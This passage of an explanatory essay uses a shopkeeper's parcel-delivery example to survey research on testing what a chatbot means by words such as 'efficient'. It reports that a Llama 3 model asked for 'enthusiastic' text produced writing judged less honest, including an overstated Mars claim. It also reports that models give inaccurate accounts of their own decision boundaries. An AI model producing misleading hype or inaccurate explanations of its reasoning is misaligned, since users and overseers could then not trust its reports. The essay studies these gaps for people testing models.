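The plug-in test directly checks the chatbot's reply, which is a phrase rather than a numerical weight. The shopkeeper replaces "most efficient" in the question with the stated definition and sees whether the answers stay the same across a range of tables.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues devised the test for words they had invented. They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the new kind, and a suitable reply, such as a single sentence. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. Because they had chosen the training examples, they knew what a good definition should achieve.

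In one early reply, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. The synonym looked like a failure, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the research, reports that "lack" captured the terse tone of the new word's answers better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

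In the main experiment, the team scored each word or description on a scale where 0 is the model's usual behaviour and 100 matches the training examples:

| What the new word meant | The new word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattering answers | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
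| Average of all seven concepts | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The long descriptions did well on average, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered twelve questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more powerful model, turned the answers into a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have relied on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers instead of on Gemma's description. The synonyms came from Gemma alone and did much worse. For long answers, it suggested "detailed", which readers would accept, but asking for a detailed answer didn't make the replies longer.

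So we can't tell whether a definition will pass the test by how right it looks. But a definition can also pass without explaining anything. In the parcel example, "Which delivery gives the most output for the least waste?" might produce the same choice as "Which is the most efficient?" in every table, because the chatbot could decide for itself what counts as "waste", just as it did with "efficient". Even the word "efficient" would pass perfectly as its own definition, and the shopkeeper would learn nothing from it.

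A useful definition must therefore also be one that a person could apply without the chatbot. "Lowest cost per parcel" qualifies, because the shopkeeper can sort the cost column in a spreadsheet and compare the top row with the chatbot's "efficient" choice. That comparison works even if the chatbot is bad at following definitions. The cheapest, quickest and lowest-energy options must differ in each table, or every definition will pass. And if the chatbot's answers to the original question vary from run to run, even the right definition won't match them all.

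### What one adjective does to a text

Many requests, such as one from the shopkeeper for an "enthusiastic" advertisement, involve no table column to sort, but we can still measure how the word changes the text. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a tool for this called TED, short for "thesaurus error detector". TED looks for pairs of words that change a model's output in similar ways when people would expect them not to.

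In outline, it works like this:

1. The model writes an "enthusiastic" article about some subject, $o_w$.
2. The tool gives the model the plain request, $x$, without the word "enthusiastic". It calculates how the numbers $e$ that represent the first token of the request would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more likely:

$$v_w = \nabla_{e} \log p(o_w \mid x)$$

3. It averages the result over 100 requests, which gives a direction for the word "enthusiastic".
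4. It does the same for other words. If two directions are nearly parallel, the words have similar effects on the model.
5. People say whether they would expect an article with the first quality to have more of the second. TED flags the pairs where the model's directions and people's expectations clash.

Jones and colleagues then tested the flagged pairs by having the model write each piece with and without the adjective in the prompt. GPT-4 judged which version had more of the unexpected quality. When they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text, GPT-4 rated the result more "dishonest" than the plain version 97 per cent of the time. In one article about the James Webb Space Telescope, the model promised to blow the reader's mind and announced water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life.

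The figure means only that GPT-4 judged 97 per cent of the articles less honest than the plain ones, not that they contained lies. GPT-4 seems to have been a reasonable judge, since the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons against three people each, and where all three agreed, GPT-4 nearly always agreed with them. Calculating directions also helped. For Llama 3's writing, the pairs that TED flagged held up in 79.7 per cent of comparisons on average, against 48.1 per cent for pairs picked only because people thought them unlikely to go together.

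The study's two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, are small and date from 2024 and 2023, and the 97 per cent figure comes from only one of them. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of current chatbots. The method could still show whether "efficient" pushes a newer model's writing towards "cheap" or "quick", but it requires the model's weights. With a closed chatbot, the shopkeeper can do only the last step, which is to request a delivery plan with and without the word "efficient" and compare the two.

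TED also averages over many requests by design, so it can show how a word usually affects a model's writing, but not which criterion the model applied in a single answer.

### Reading the original calculation

Every test so far relies on new conversations. The model's internal activity can provide evidence about the original one, because running the same weights on the same text reproduces the same states. A researcher with access to the model could rerun the shopkeeper's conversation up to the word "The" and examine the states from which the network calculated "van".

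Gurnee and colleagues' method is a good candidate for this kind of test. It finds the J-space, the patterns that a model can readily put into words. If "cheapest" appeared there just before the model wrote "van", that would suggest the model was judging efficiency by cost, though the cost column alone might have made the word appear.

A swap like the one between "spider" and "ant" would help to settle this. The researcher would replace the pattern for "cheapest" with the one for "greenest" and see whether "bike" becomes the likeliest answer. If it does, the "cheapest" pattern helped produce the original answer. If nothing changes, the pattern may have been present without affecting the answer.

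A failed swap would not rule out cost, because such swaps don't always work. Nor would a missing word, because Claude can use information that never appears in its J-space. The price test is an independent check. If "cheapest" drove the answer, the answer should switch to the bike at about 2.60 euros, and a switch at 2.30 would mean the reading had missed something.

A shopkeeper who uses a commercial chatbot can't run these tests, because the company keeps the model's weights private. But a researcher could run them on an open model, and a company could run them on its own.

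### Fixing the definition in advance

A shopkeeper who cares more about the next delivery than about explaining the last answer can write "efficient means lowest cost per parcel" in the first message. Anyone can then check whether the row the chatbot chooses has the lowest cost per parcel, although this doesn't reveal what the chatbot meant by "efficient" before.

Even social scientists often don't define the concepts they use a language model to measure. In *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), Desai, Card and Jacobs reviewed 50 such measurement tasks from papers in eight leading journals. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase and didn't define it. Only four had prompts with a detailed definition of what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues argue that researchers who leave out the definition leave the choice of meaning to the model.

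Supplying a definition doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models classification tasks with definitions of the labels, some deliberately wrong. One task was to say whether a first sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. The wrong definition of "contradiction" was that the second sentence *must* be true if the first is. A model that follows its instructions should do badly with such definitions.

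Llama 3 scored 0.36 with correct definitions of the labels and 0.08 with wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored 0.23 with correct definitions and 0.22 with wrong ones, so it seems to have largely ignored the definitions and used the labels' ordinary meanings. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with correct definitions and declined to answer when they were wrong.

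These models are old. In Wu and Xiao's more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra almost always followed a redefinition, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often didn't. Desai and colleagues cite Halterman and Keith's finding that detailed stipulated definitions can make a model's labels less accurate.

To test whether the chatbot follows the definition, the shopkeeper can give it one table in which the cheapest option is also the slowest, uses the most energy and sits in the last row. If the chatbot still picks that option, the definition is probably working.

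Words like "safe" are harder to stipulate, because no single column measures them. Pita proposes splitting such a concept into parts, asking the model about each part separately, and requiring it to quote the text that supports each answer. A rule written in advance then combines the answers. The shopkeeper might ask separately whether a delivery firm insures the parcel, tracks it, and requires a signature, and count the firm as safe only if all three answers are yes. The chatbot can still get a part wrong, but it no longer decides what "safe" means, and the quotation shows where to look for the mistake.

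### Asking what would reverse the answer

Once the chatbot has answered, a better follow-up question asks for something that a test can contradict. The chatbot can answer "What did you mean by 'efficient'?" with a dictionary definition, but it has to name a column and a number to answer "Which quantity did you compare, and how high would the van's price have to go before you chose the bike?"

Models often answer questions of this kind poorly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which predates the simulatability study, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions from a few facts, such as whether a house would sell for more than 1.5 million dollars given its size and number of rooms. They then asked each model to change the facts so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and tested the changed facts in a fresh conversation.

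When the researchers asked only for a change, the models almost always found one that worked, but it was usually far too big. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest house the rules allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. In the parcel example, this would be like answering "I would choose the bike if the van cost 50 euros", which is surely true but useless.

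When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change, the models mostly made changes that were too small to work. In predictions of people's income, the share of changes that worked fell from about 97 to 36 per cent. Inconsistent predictions don't seem to explain this. For Llama 3.3 70B, they reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91.4 per cent of the model's failed changes failed under every wording.

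Larger models may be better at finding changes that work. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would flip, for instance from positive to negative for a film review. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at one billion. Flipping the verdict on a film review by swapping "terrible" for "great" is also easier than hitting an exact threshold in a row of numbers.

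Kalyvas and colleagues found that in 12 of 20 comparisons, the edits worked best when the model made them in the same conversation as its original verdict, which is where the shopkeeper would ask. They also found that having the model first pick out the main reasons for its verdict made its edits look more sensible to people but less likely to work. So the shopkeeper may do better to ask for the switch price directly than to ask for an explanation first.

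The shopkeeper should test the chatbot's prediction in a new conversation, using the original wording and leaving the prediction out. If the chatbot claims that it compared only costs and would switch at 2.60 euros, the shopkeeper can try the van at 2.55 and at 2.65. The claim passes if the chatbot picks the van at 2.55 and the bike at 2.65. It could have worked out 2.60 from the table without any memory of its reasons, but the prediction would still be right about how it chooses. If it picks the bike at 2.55, something besides cost counted in the bike's favour, and the shopkeeper can find out how much by lowering the van's price until the chatbot picks the van again.
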